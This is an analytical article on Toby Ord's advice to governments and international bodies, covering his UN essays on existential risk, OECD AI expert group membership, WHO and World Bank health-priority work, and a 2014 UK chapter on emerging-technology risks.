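# Toby Ord's advice to governments and international bodies

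## Who Toby Ord is and what is publicly known of his advisory roles

Toby Ord, born in Melbourne in 1979, is an Australian moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He also co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about risks that could end humanity or wreck its prospects. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on humanity's long-term future, and stayed there until the institute closed on April 16, 2024. The Decoder recounts the closure in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Ord is now a Senior Researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to his biographies, he has advised governments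 and international bodies.

Ord began with global poverty. His early work argued that aid has done a great deal of good on average and could do far more if donors set better priorities. He extended this concern to human extinction, reasoning that if a stranger in another country matters as much as a neighbour, so does a stranger who will live centuries from now, and that person's existence may depend on what people do today. An early biography, DCP3's *Toby Ord*, from a project on health priorities in poorer countries, describes him as working on aid spending and global catastrophes at the same time.

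In an essay for the United Nations Development Programme, Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The essay accompanies the chapter *Empowering people for equity, innovation and stewardship of nature* (UNDP, 2020). His definition covers extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population and left the rest to rebuild would not qualify. In *Future Proof*, a report on UK policy, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) use "extreme risk" for the wider class that includes such disasters. They also repeat the best-known estimate from *The Precipice*, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

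### One sentence, five versions

Most readers will learn of Ord's advisory work from a single sentence near the end of a biography, and the bodies listed in that sentence vary. The versions on the website Edge and in *Future Proof* each list seven, but not the same seven. His American publisher's author page, Hachette Book Group's *Toby Ord*, lists five. A bookseller's page, Google Play's *Toby Ord*, adds the AI company DeepMind and ends with "among others". His current Oxford page, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*, lists four.

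| Body | Edge | Ord and colleagues | Hachette Book Group | Google Play | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| UK Prime Minister's Office | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| World Bank | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| World Economic Forum | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| US National Intelligence Council | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
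| UK Cabinet Office | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| UK Government Office for Science | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| United Nations | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| OECD | no | no | no | no | yes |
| DeepMind | no | no | no | yes | no |

Only the World Health Organization and the Prime Minister's Office appear in all five. The absence of other names from some of them says little, and does not mean a claim was retracted. There is good reason to name three Whitehall offices in a report aimed at Whitehall, and little reason to name an American intelligence body. The current Oxford page may just be shorter.

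The agreement between the versions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Author biographies usually come from the author, so Ord is probably the source for all five pages that name the World Health Organization. None of the five gives a date, a subject or terms of appointment for any of the roles, so a reader cannot tell whether Ord advised an organisation for an afternoon or for several years, or whether the subject was malaria or artificial intelligence.

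### What "advised" can mean

The verb covers at least four relations between an outside expert and an official body.

An expert can advise a government or international body in several ways. One is to join an official group, for which the body picks the members, sets the question and usually keeps a list of who attended. Another is to write a text that the body has commissioned, such as the chapter Ord co-wrote for the Government Office for Science in 2014. Private meetings, like the one Ord had in Downing Street, may matter more than any document and leave the least record. An expert can also send in evidence or a report that nobody in office asked for. *Future Proof* is closest to this last kind, since it addresses the government, offers to brief it and gives costs for its proposals. Such a text is excellent evidence of what Ord wanted, but it gives very little indication of whether ministers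 wanted to hear it.

All of this concerns access, and a well-connected adviser can still change nothing. Evidence of influence comes in grades, and they run roughly as follows, from strong to weak:

1. An official who was involved says that the advice changed a decision. Even here some caution is in order, since officials tend to be gracious about people who helped them for free.
2. A government or agency document cites the advice. Somebody read it, then, though a citation can also decorate a decision that was already made.
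3. A body adopts a proposal distinctive enough to point back to its author. How much this proves depends on how many other people were pushing the same idea. "Take AI seriously" identifies nobody; a particular new post with a particular remit might.
4. An event merely follows the advice. This is close to no evidence at all. Governments had reasons of their own to think about pandemics after 2020.

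Strictly defined, a traceable effect is a later decision or text that a document links to Ord's advice. An official's statement or a citation can establish that link. If a government or international body adopts a distinctive proposal he made, that is circumstantial evidence of his influence, but timing alone is not evidence.

### The World Economic Forum and the National Intelligence Council

Four of the five biographies mention the World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting. Web searches turn up no Forum event, panel or report that names Ord, so the biographies are the only known public evidence for the role. He may have spoken at a workshop, answered an expert survey or served on a council for years, and "advised" would be a fair word for any of these. Without a text or a date for the advice, its influence can't be graded.

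The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence community, is a better test because it publishes a report in which an adviser on existential risk might plausibly be named. The report, *Global Trends*, surveys the next two decades and has come out every four years since 1997, early in each presidential term. The *Foreword* to the seventh edition, dated March 2021, describes wide consultation outside government, with academics, business leaders, civil society groups and high school students.

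The acknowledgements in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* run to three pages. The Council thanks ten universities by name, all of them American, and around a hundred individual scholars and experts who reviewed drafts, wrote papers or led workshops. Ord is not among them. Neither is the Future of Humanity Institute or the University of Oxford. (Oxford Economics is there, but that is a forecasting firm.)

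A single conversation or workshop with Ord could easily have gone unrecorded, since the Council writes that it "cannot thank every contributor". He is unlikely to have had a leading part in this edition, because the Council thanks even minor helpers. But the biographies do not connect Ord with *Global Trends*. His advice may have gone into an earlier edition, or into work that the Council never published. For this role as well, the biographies are the only public evidence found so far. Even a record of him contributing to *Global Trends* would link him only indirectly to policy, because the Council states that *Global Trends* does not advocate policy positions.

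### Two essays for the United Nations

The entry for the United Nations is better supported. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Report, best known for ranking countries by health, education and income. The *Human Development Report 2020*, which focused on the pressure people put on the planet, included an essay on existential risk under Ord's name. In a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord explained that he had often used these reports in his poverty research and was glad to "give something back". He added that the UN already dealt with single dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, but had done less on existential risk as a whole. It is unclear who approached whom. The essay came out before the 2021 biography that mentions the UN, and it is the most likely basis for that claim.

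In the essay, Ord first considers natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were as high as 1 in 300 per century, the probability of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/300)^2000, or about 0.1 percent. Since humanity did survive, the true risk is almost certainly lower, and Ord thinks 1 in 2,000 per century or less is more likely. Humanity's long survival does not give the same reassurance about risks from human action, because seventy-five years with nuclear weapons is too short a record to show that a century with them is safe. Ord asks how confident anyone would be that humanity could get through 300 centuries like the twentieth, and concludes that human-made risks are probably now larger than natural ones.

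Ord argues that governments neglect the problem partly because protection from extinction is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. He adds that treaties develop more slowly than technology, and that national leaders see the task as beyond their role but have never given it to an international institution. The idea of protecting humanity from extinction is also very new. As an example of the resulting neglect, he cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which had four employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's.

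Ord discusses AI in only one sentence, which names advanced artificial intelligence, along with nanotechnology, as one of the other important technological risks "on the horizon". An endnote cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. He does not explain how AI might cause a catastrophe or propose how to govern it. AI does add to the variety of risks, which is his reason for wanting a more unified approach in place of separate communities that each deal with one danger. The brevity probably reflects the readership more than Ord's own priorities, since in February 2020 he was urging academics to think much harder about dangers that included rogue AI, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020).

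Ord wrote for the series again two years later. In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, published in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022*, Ord (2022) took up the question that the first essay had left open. He argues that besides dealing with today's risks, the world needs the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes to keep risk low for good. An institution with that purpose would need first-rate forecasting, trust across many countries, the power to coordinate states that bear unequal burdens, and support that lasts for generations. Ord suggests the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model for building trust, and cites national constitutions as proof that rules can bind for centuries. He concedes that nations are not yet willing to give up the sovereignty this would require. The essay does not name AI, although its phrase "new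 technologies and developments" would cover it.

In *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, the editors of the website that reprinted the essay doubt that political elites could generate the trust Ord wants, and argue that it has to grow from communities upwards. That is a fair worry about legitimacy, but it is less clear how local groups would verify a weapons treaty, and Ord's case for international bodies depends largely on that sort of coordination.

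Both essays are public, signed and easy to date, so they are better evidence than the biographies provide for most of Ord's roles. But publishing them did not commit UNDP to his proposals.

### The OECD expert group

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates policy, is the only body in the table that certainly heard from Ord in a setting devoted to AI. Its summary of the second meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures lists him among 37 participants, including OECD staff (OECD, 2024). The meeting was held online twice, on September 18 and 20, 2023, to suit different time zones. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who was one of the three co-chairs, are also listed. The list shows only that Ord attended. He was probably a member, since this was a meeting of the group, but his profile on the organisation's AI site, OECD's *Toby Ord*,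 gives no role or dates.

The experts spent much of the meeting on a survey. The OECD had asked group members to rate 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions) from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for how much like-minded governments could do about them. Experts seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm and that more controlled release might help. They converged on controlling dangerous models and preventing concentrations of power. They disagreed about whether nuclear treaties are a useful precedent and whether debate should prioritize AI's broad social effects over narrower safety questions.

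There is no way to know which of these opinions were Ord's. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it, and the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) had promised unattributed summaries from the start.

The same note included plans for a final report with policy recommendations. The OECD later published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which it says draws on insights from the expert group. The report lists ten priority benefits of AI and ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, failures in critical systems and the concentration of power. Ord's contribution cannot be separated from those of some thirty other experts.

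## Advice to the WHO and the World Bank on health priorities

In March 2013 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published an essay by Ord on how governments and donors should choose between health programmes. He thought most of these funders paid so little attention to cost-effectiveness, the benefit per unit of money spent, that they could easily lose nearly all the good their money might do. The following month he took part in a World Health Organization working group and met representatives of the World Bank. This part of his advisory work concerned health in poorer countries, and none of the documents on it discusses existential risk or AI.

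### The argument from cost-effectiveness

Training a guide dog and its new owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Surgery in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, costs less than $20 per patient cured. For the price of one dog, a donor could cure more than 2,000 people. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) concludes that if people count equally, paying for the dog wastes about 99.95 percent of the possible value.

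Most choices are harder to compare, because the benefits differ in kind. One programme prevents deaths and another prevents deafness. Health economists handle this with a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the condition × its severity, from 0 to 1)

In Ord's example, a condition makes someone deaf for the last ten years of life and kills them five years early. Deafness has a severity of about 0.333, so the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333), or roughly 8.3 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). An intervention's cost-effectiveness is the number of DALYs it averts per dollar.

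Ord took his data from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, whose second edition (2006) estimated the cost-effectiveness of 108 interventions. The worst, treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, an AIDS-related cancer, averted 0.02 DALYs per $1,000. The median intervention averted 5 and the best averted 300, so the best was 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Even among HIV and AIDS programmes, educating high-risk groups did 1,400 times as much good per dollar as treating Kaposi's sarcoma.

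Ord made the same case after the Covid pandemic to a UK parliamentary committee that was asking whether aid reduces poverty. In his written evidence, Ord used rounder figures: the best interventions were about 100 times as cost-effective as the median, and the median about 100 times as cost-effective as the worst. He added that if you picked two at random, the better one would be on average 100 times as good. (A few extreme pairs can pull up an average of ratios, so the gap in a typical pair may be a good deal smaller.)

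His most practical point is that donors can save more lives by moving money they already have to better interventions. Suppose a budget saves 1,000 lives in its present use and would save 10,000 in another. Moving it would save 9,000 more, nine-tenths of what a second budget of the same size would save if spent on the better option. If the better option is *r* times as good, moving the money does (*r* − 1)/*r* as much good as spending an equal sum of new money on that option. That is only 9 percent when the better option is 10 percent better, but 99 percent when it is 100 times as good. Ord recommended that donors actively search the whole field and spend most of their health funds on the very best interventions.

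The estimates are rough, and errors partly explain which interventions come out at the top and bottom of the list. Ord replied that even if the best interventions were a tenth as good as they looked and the worst ten times better, a factor of 150 would remain. This is convincing as a comparison of the best with the worst, but less so for a health ministry whose programmes are about average, because the same correction to the best intervention shrinks its lead over the median from 60 times to 6. Cheap programmes also run out of people to reach. Once every child in a district gets vitamin A, more money for vitamin A achieves nothing, and the ministry has to move down the list. In his evidence to Parliament, Ord also conceded a point missing from the main argument of 2013, that a good aid portfolio might spend substantially on work whose cost-effectiveness nobody can measure.

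Some critics object on principle that health policy should also respect rights and fairness. Ord answered that every plausible ethical theory treats consequences as important, particularly when lives are at stake or thousands of people are affected. He said it may be worse to treat a million people in a fairly rich city than a million spread between the city and the poorer countryside, but not so much worse that 99 percent of the value disappears. He thought factoring in equity was a real problem, but a smaller one than the failure to help more people instead of fewer.

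### The WHO Consultative Group

More than seventy countries had asked the WHO for help in moving toward universal health coverage, which means that everyone can get the health services they need at a price they can afford. In 2012 the WHO set up a Consultative Group on Equity and Universal Health Coverage to advise on how to do this fairly. Ord was one of its 18 members, who included ethicists, economists, policy experts and doctors. The group met three times, in Stavanger, Boston and Geneva, and published its final report, *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage*, in May 2014. Trygve Ottersen and Ole Norheim were the lead authors. The report states that the group's views are not necessarily WHO policy.

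No country can pay for every useful treatment at once, so a government must decide which services to add first, which people to include first, and how to replace clinic fees with taxes or insurance premiums. The group proposed three principles for these decisions: coverage should be based on need, with priority for the worse off; money should go to the most cost-effective policies; and people should contribute according to their ability to pay.

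A ministry first sorts services into high, medium and low priority classes by cost-effectiveness, measured as the cost per healthy life year gained as a share of the country's GDP per person. The classes overlap by design. A service in an overlap moves up a class if it does well on other criteria, chiefly helping the worse off and protecting people from ruinous medical bills, and down a class if it does badly. The group illustrated the method with hypothetical decisions in Kenya, but each country would have to set its own cut-offs.

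| Service | Cost per healthy life year, as a share of GDP per person | Expected priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment | under 10% | high | cheap enough to need no further test |
| Traffic safety regulation | 80% | high | in an overlap, but road accidents often kill the young |
| Treatment for mild asthma | 149% | medium | barely in an overlap, so it would need very strong support from other criteria |
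| Dialysis for kidney failure | over 3,000% | low | protects families from large bills, but costs far too much |

The group favoured judging who is "worse off" by their health over a whole lifetime. For example, one adult may have lost their sight when young, while another was healthy until a recent, moderate problem with walking. If treating either costs the same and brings the same gain in health, the group would treat the blind adult first, because that person has had less health over their life. The same reasoning favours services against diseases that kill early, such as malaria.

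The report leaves a good deal to national choice, but it lists five trade-offs as generally unacceptable:

1. Expanding low- or medium-priority services before nearly everyone has the high-priority ones. A poor country should not extend coverage of coronary bypass surgery while many women still give birth without skilled help.
2. Giving high priority to a very costly service because it spares families large bills, when the health gain is very small next to cheaper alternatives.
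3. Extending coverage to better-off groups before worse-off ones when the costs and benefits are not vastly different.
4. Opening a universal scheme only to people who can pay, and leaving informal workers and the poor until later because this is easier.
5. Replacing fees with compulsory prepayment in a way that makes the system as a whole less progressive.

The group rejected ranking by cost-effectiveness alone because that method gives a healthy year the same value whether it goes to someone who has had few of them or many. It gave fairness more weight than Ord's essay does. In the Kenyan example, traffic regulation is placed in the same class as tuberculosis treatment, though it costs at least eight times as much per healthy year. But the disagreement is limited. The third trade-off applies only when costs and benefits are "not vastly different", and the group allowed possible exceptions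 to all five trade-offs where a policy would bring vastly greater total benefits. Ord's argument is about vast differences, and he and the group recommend the same thing where one service does a hundred times as much good as another, as with tuberculosis treatment and dialysis.

One passage of the report sounds very much like Ord. The group calculated that $1,000 spent on adding vitamin A and zinc to food saves almost 60 healthy life years, while the same sum spent on dialysis saves 0.02, so choosing dialysis loses 99.97 percent of the possible benefit. It also called efficiency an ethical concern, not just an economic one. Ord may have drafted this passage or argued for it, but the economists in the group would have known such figures too, and the members did not sign individual passages.

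### The World Bank and Disease Control Priorities

According to *Giving What We Can*, a 2014 University of Oxford case study, Ord and World Bank representatives met in April 2013 and discussed whether the Bank might undertake a major project to set global priorities. Oxford wrote the case study for the UK's national research assessment, in which universities earn funding partly by showing that their research had effects outside academia, so it had an incentive to present Ord's influence favourably. There is no public sign of what the Bank decided or who asked for the meeting.

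Ord's work with *Disease Control Priorities*, the source of his figures, is better documented. The World Bank began the series in 1993 to help poorer countries get more health for their money. At a workshop in Surajkund, India, in early 2012, Ord gave a presentation on what the third edition (DCP3) should contain, and he contributed to a project conference in April 2013. Giving What We Can's *Toby Ord and DCP3* (2014) reports that by May 2014 he was on the advisory panel to its editors and in a technical group on how to present the findings. The panel was probably the Advisory Committee to the Editors, which, according to DCP3, guided the project's scope and oversaw peer review. An international network of medical academies and its American affiliate had set up the committee, so it was a step removed from the Bank's own decisions.

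The editors of DCP3 had to decide whether to compare the cost-effectiveness of interventions across all diseases, as the second edition had done. This question was central to Ord's argument. The initial plan was to leave the comparison out, because many estimates had wide margins of error and a single ranked list would look more exact than it was. The figures in such a list may also not be comparable, because studies of different diseases often measure a treatment against different alternatives or use different discount rates, as WHO specialists note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on "The World Health Organization Choosing Interventions That Are Cost-Effective (WHO-CHOICE) Update"* (2021).

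Giving What We Can took the opposing view that an uncertain estimate is still the best available guess, and that donors who act on best guesses will help more people on average than donors who ignore them. A minister with one budget for cancer and malaria has to compare the two, even without a table of estimates. The remedy for false precision is to show the uncertainty. The argument seems right as long as readers treat a hundredfold gap as informative and a twofold gap as noise, which is roughly how Ord used the second edition.

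By May 2014 the editors had put the comparison back into the plan, and it was eventually published. An annex to the final volume, Horton's *Details of Interventions* (2018), lists interventions in order of cost per DALY averted. Ord would have wanted this outcome, and he was advising the editors around that time, but no known source credits him with the reversal. Giving What We Can had every reason to mention such a success by its founder, but its post about his role does not mention it.

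Cost-effectiveness did not become the only test. Jamison, Alwan and colleagues, in *Universal Health Coverage and Intersectoral Action for Health*, the opening chapter of the final volume, call it typically the most important consideration, alongside the burden of each disease, protection from poverty and the distribution of benefits. They recommend 218 health services as essential and pick out 97 of them as a highest-priority package for the poorest countries. (One group of measures covers pandemic preparedness, as a matter of ordinary public health.)

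Their estimates allow a rough check on the value of setting priorities. In low-income countries, the smaller package would cost an extra $23 billion a year and prevent about 1.6 million premature deaths in 2030. The full set would cost an extra $48 billion and prevent about 2 million. That is about $14,000 per death prevented for the first $23 billion and about $62,000 for the rest. This fourfold difference is a strong reason to start with the smaller package, though it is far less than a hundredfold. Each package averages over many services, the editors had already screened out the services that offered the worst value, and the money is also meant to do more than prevent deaths.

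Ord is one of that chapter's 78 authors and also signed the companion paper in *The Lancet*, *Universal health coverage and intersectoral action for health* (2017). Jamison and colleagues write that the chapter's authors and the series editors consolidated the packages, so he may have contributed to them. They thank the advisory committee as a group, without naming its members.

### The Global Burden of Disease consultation

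Ord also joined a conference in Seattle at which philosophers and economists advised the Global Burden of Disease study on how to measure the badness of disease and disability. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, not the WHO, ran that study.

Two features of the older DALY were open to ethical challenge. Age weights made a year of life in young adulthood count for more than a year in infancy or old age, and discounting made future health count for less than present health. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a healthy year two decades from now counts for only about 55 percent of one today. The edition of the study published in December 2012 dropped both features. Ord had also discussed discount rates at the Surajkund workshop, and he wrote in his 2013 essay that he shared many of the common worries about how researchers calculate DALYs. But the essay did not specify which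 worries he shared, and he was one of many people consulted.

### What followed, and who got the credit

Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, endorsed its report in full. In Ethiopia, the health ministry asked Norheim to advise on its review of essential services in 2018 and 2019. Officials and researchers adopted seven criteria, including the report's main three, and used them to rank 1,018 possible interventions. They classed 594 as high priority, and the ministry committed to providing 540 of those free. These figures come from LSE's *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage*, another case study for the national research assessment. In Norway, a commission that Norheim led cited the report in its advice to the government, according to Ottersen, Norheim and colleagues' *Making Fair Choices on the Path to Universal Health Coverage* on the group's website. The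 government softened the commission's formula for favouring the worse off, but parliament's health committee backed the general approach.

The best testimony about individual contributions concerns Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at LSE, rather than Ord. Ottersen told LSE that Voorhoeve was "a key voice" for the principles the group adopted, which combine the greatest total benefit with special concern for the worse off, and that his input "substantially shaped" the report. LSE adds that some members were utilitarians who wanted only to maximise health-related wellbeing, but it does not name them, so it would be a guess to include Ord.

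No comparable statement about Ord has been found. He appears on the group's website only in the list of members, and he is not an author of any of the follow-up articles listed there. The closest is a remark by Owen Barder of the Center for Global Development, whom the University of Oxford quotes as praising Ord in 2012 for pushing the aid world to focus on what has the biggest impact. Barder was not speaking for the WHO or the Bank, and he did not name any decision that Ord had changed.

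The report's content makes it even harder to credit Ord with influencing it. Oxford had predicted that the WHO text would put special emphasis on the cost-effectiveness he advocated, and the report did make cost-effectiveness its starting point. But according to LSE, much of the WHO's earlier advice had already relied on cost-effectiveness alone. The group added the concern for fairness, the part furthest from Ord's own emphasis. The criteria were also not distinctive enough to be traced to one person, since Norheim (2016), in *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage*, describes all three as widely accepted among ethicists.

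Governments have also used DCP3, which recommends 29 priority measures outside the health sector on problems such as tobacco and air pollution. Between 2019 and 2022, a committee led by Pakistan's health ministry reviewed these measures and sorted them into immediate, medium-term and long-term plans, according to *How Intersectoral Priority Setting Can Support Action on Social Determinants of Health* (2026). Dozens of editors and authors worked on the list of measures, and nobody has traced an item on it to Ord.

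## Advice on emerging technology to Downing Street and the Government Office for Science, to 2014

Ord's earliest known advice to a government about dangerous technology was a conversation at 10 Downing Street, the British Prime Minister's office. He met a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister. According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, they discussed the possible dangers of future technologies, the need for good institutions to oversee their development, and ways of thinking about the future. The institute did not name the adviser, say who requested the meeting or report any result.

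The notice has no date, and the institute wrote only that Ord had gone there "last week". But the institute numbered the posts on its website, and the notice's number falls between those of two other posts. The lower-numbered post, *Why systemic risk in catastrophe modelling is crucially important*, is about a partnership with the insurer Amlin, which the university announced on May 30, 2013, in the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013). The higher-numbered post, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong's "A little talk about the Future"* (2013), is dated September 5. If the numbers follow the order of posting, the meeting took place around the summer of 2013.

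The University of Oxford's case study on Giving What We Can also mentions talks between Ord and a special adviser to the Prime Minister. These may have been the meeting about technology, but nothing shows that they were. The case study gives no date or subject for the talks, and lists them with Ord's work on aid, next to his contacts with the development secretary and the World Health Organization. Ord had also been in touch with Downing Street by December 2012, when the journalist Nicholas Hellen mentioned discussions there, according to Giving What We Can's summary of his article on charitable giving, *The Sunday Times* (2012). If the meeting about technology was in 2013, there were at least two contacts, and the case study could refer to either.

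Oxford submitted a separate case study on existential risk, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, which mentions neither Ord nor Downing Street. This is only a slight reason to think that the talks in the first case study were about aid, because the second concentrates on the research of Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute reported at the time that Bostrom himself visited Downing Street on November 12, 2013, to advise on existential risk and more effective institutions.

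### A chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser

Ord's next contribution is much better documented. He and Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the tenth of twelve chapters in the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014). The book is a companion to the first annual report by Mark Walport, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Walport's report was about innovation and risk, and drew on the book's chapters by outside experts.

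The contributors gave their time for free. The volume has a disclaimer that its views are not the policy of any government or organisation. Walport, who had asked for Ord's analysis, described the chapters as the authors' personal views, but also called them important evidence that had helped him develop his own conclusions.

Beckstead and Ord (2014) began *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* by acknowledging the benefits of innovation. Average income in the UK had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years, and life expectancy had doubled from about 40 to 80, even after accounting for all industrial accidents and unforeseen side effects. Unprecedented risks were possible exceptions to this pattern of net benefit. Biotechnology might produce weapons worse than any natural disease, one country might alter the global climate on its own, and rapid progress in AI might give a single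 country a decisive strategic advantage.

### The bound on natural extinction

The chapter is about human-made existential risks, and Beckstead and Ord first had to show why these deserve more attention than asteroids or supervolcanoes. Their argument is an early version of the one Ord later made for the UN, with a second species added. For the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* they tried a risk of 1 in 500 per century. For *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries, they tried 1 in 5,000:

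(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 1.8%

(1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 ≈ 2.7%

These chances of surviving that long are so small that the true risk is probably lower. Beckstead and Ord wrote that both results are less than 2 percent, but the result for *Homo erectus* is higher. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the 2 percent threshold, and a risk of 1 in 4,600 instead of 1 in 5,000 would bring the *Homo erectus* result below it.

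A more serious objection came from their own colleagues. Bostrom and others had argued that people can only look back on a past that someone survived, so the human record would seem reassuring even if the risk had been high and humanity had been lucky. The calculation doesn't account for this. But Beckstead and Ord also cited the median lifespan of a mammal species, about 2.2 million years. This evidence is much less vulnerable to the objection, since human existence doesn't depend on how long most other mammal species lasted. A constant risk that left half of all species alive after 2.2 million years would be about 1 in 32,000 per century.

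As an example of human-made risk, Beckstead and Ord cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even". They doubted that humanity could get through 500 centuries of that kind of danger, let alone 5,000. Kennedy's estimate was an impression, and it was of the chance of war rather than extinction, but the natural risk is so low that the comparison can hold despite considerable uncertainty. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three, a 0.6 percent chance of such a war ending humanity would have been enough to give that single crisis an extinction risk of 1 in 500.

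Beckstead and Ord expected some new technologies to be at least as dangerous. Mousepox is normally harmless to mice, but in 2001 Australian researchers accidentally created a strain that killed 60 percent of them, including mice immune to the original virus. By 2003 another team had raised the death rate to 100 percent, though it also found treatments that worked. Beckstead and Ord took this as a sign that engineering could remove the natural limits on how deadly a disease becomes. They added that ordinary pandemics were the greater threat at the time.

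### What AI researchers thought

Beckstead and Ord distinguished narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, from general AI, which could think and plan in every domain where humans can. General AI existed only "in very primitive forms" in 2014. Because there was so little to examine directly, they turned to the opinions of AI researchers and found two conflicting sources.

One was a 2012 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person. Twenty-nine researchers replied. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Respondents also divided 100 percent between five possible effects on humanity:

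| Overall effect on humanity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% |

Beckstead and Ord attributed these five figures to the median respondent as well. The figures add up to exactly 100, which separate medians seldom do, so they are probably averages. In that case, a few very worried researchers could account for much of the 8 percent.

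The dates record what some experts believed in 2012. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a harder milestone, AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Beckstead and Ord thought it would be a mistake to take the survey at face value, and gave four reasons:

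1. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, which does not make them experts on how radical progress would affect society.
2. Past predictions about AI have a mixed record.
3. The probabilities express personal confidence and are not precise estimates of an objective chance.
4. Only 29 of 100 people answered, and they may not represent the field.

Bostrom also directed the research programmes where both authors worked, so they had a reason to be seen handling the survey with care. They had been less careful two months earlier, in September 2014, when they, Bostrom and four others wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. Its main text attributes the forecasts to "leading AI researchers" without mentioning the low response rate, and gives the chance of an extremely bad outcome as 7 percent instead of 8.

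The other source showed much less concern about AI. In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence brought together about 20 leading researchers to discuss the social effects of their work. One of three subgroups considered the radical long-term possibilities. Its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine capabilities, and of people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They wanted to explain to the public why scientists were comfortable, and to turn attention to nearer-term problems. But they also favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which people worried about losing control would support too.

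Beckstead and Ord welcomed the panel's work but doubted that it had reported the field's opinion accurately. The survey suggested wider concern, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun to say publicly that AI might be an existential risk. Nobody at the meeting represented the worried researchers or members of the public. The panel gave no reasons for its scepticism, and its language suggested that such worries came from non-experts and science fiction. Beckstead and Ord questioned whether anyone was an expert on AI's long-term future, and so whether AI researchers were entitled to dismiss outsiders.

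The complaint about missing reasons is the strongest, since a reader cannot check a conclusion given without an argument. The appeal to the survey is weaker. Beckstead and Ord warned that its 29 replies might not represent the field, then used them as evidence of what the field thought. People who worry about a danger may be more willing to answer questions about it. Still, the survey shows that some prominent researchers saw a serious risk, which is enough to support Beckstead and Ord's conclusion that nobody could rule out a genuine risk and that this justified investigating it.

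### Why these risks are hard to manage

The chapter lists four difficulties for regulators:

1. The stakes are so high that even a very small probability can mean an unacceptable expected cost. Governments should therefore be highly certain that they have taken all reasonable steps against any threat with enough scientific plausibility.
2. The technologies are likely to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Small states, or groups that are not states at all, may eventually be able to cause global harm.
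3. Development may be fast enough to take politicians by surprise.
4. Trial and error won't work when the first error could be the last, so governments have to prepare while the threat and the remedies are still speculative.

The first of these depends heavily on what counts as "enough" plausibility, which Beckstead and Ord did not specify. Without a threshold, people could use any frightening story with a large enough death toll to claim a share of the budget.

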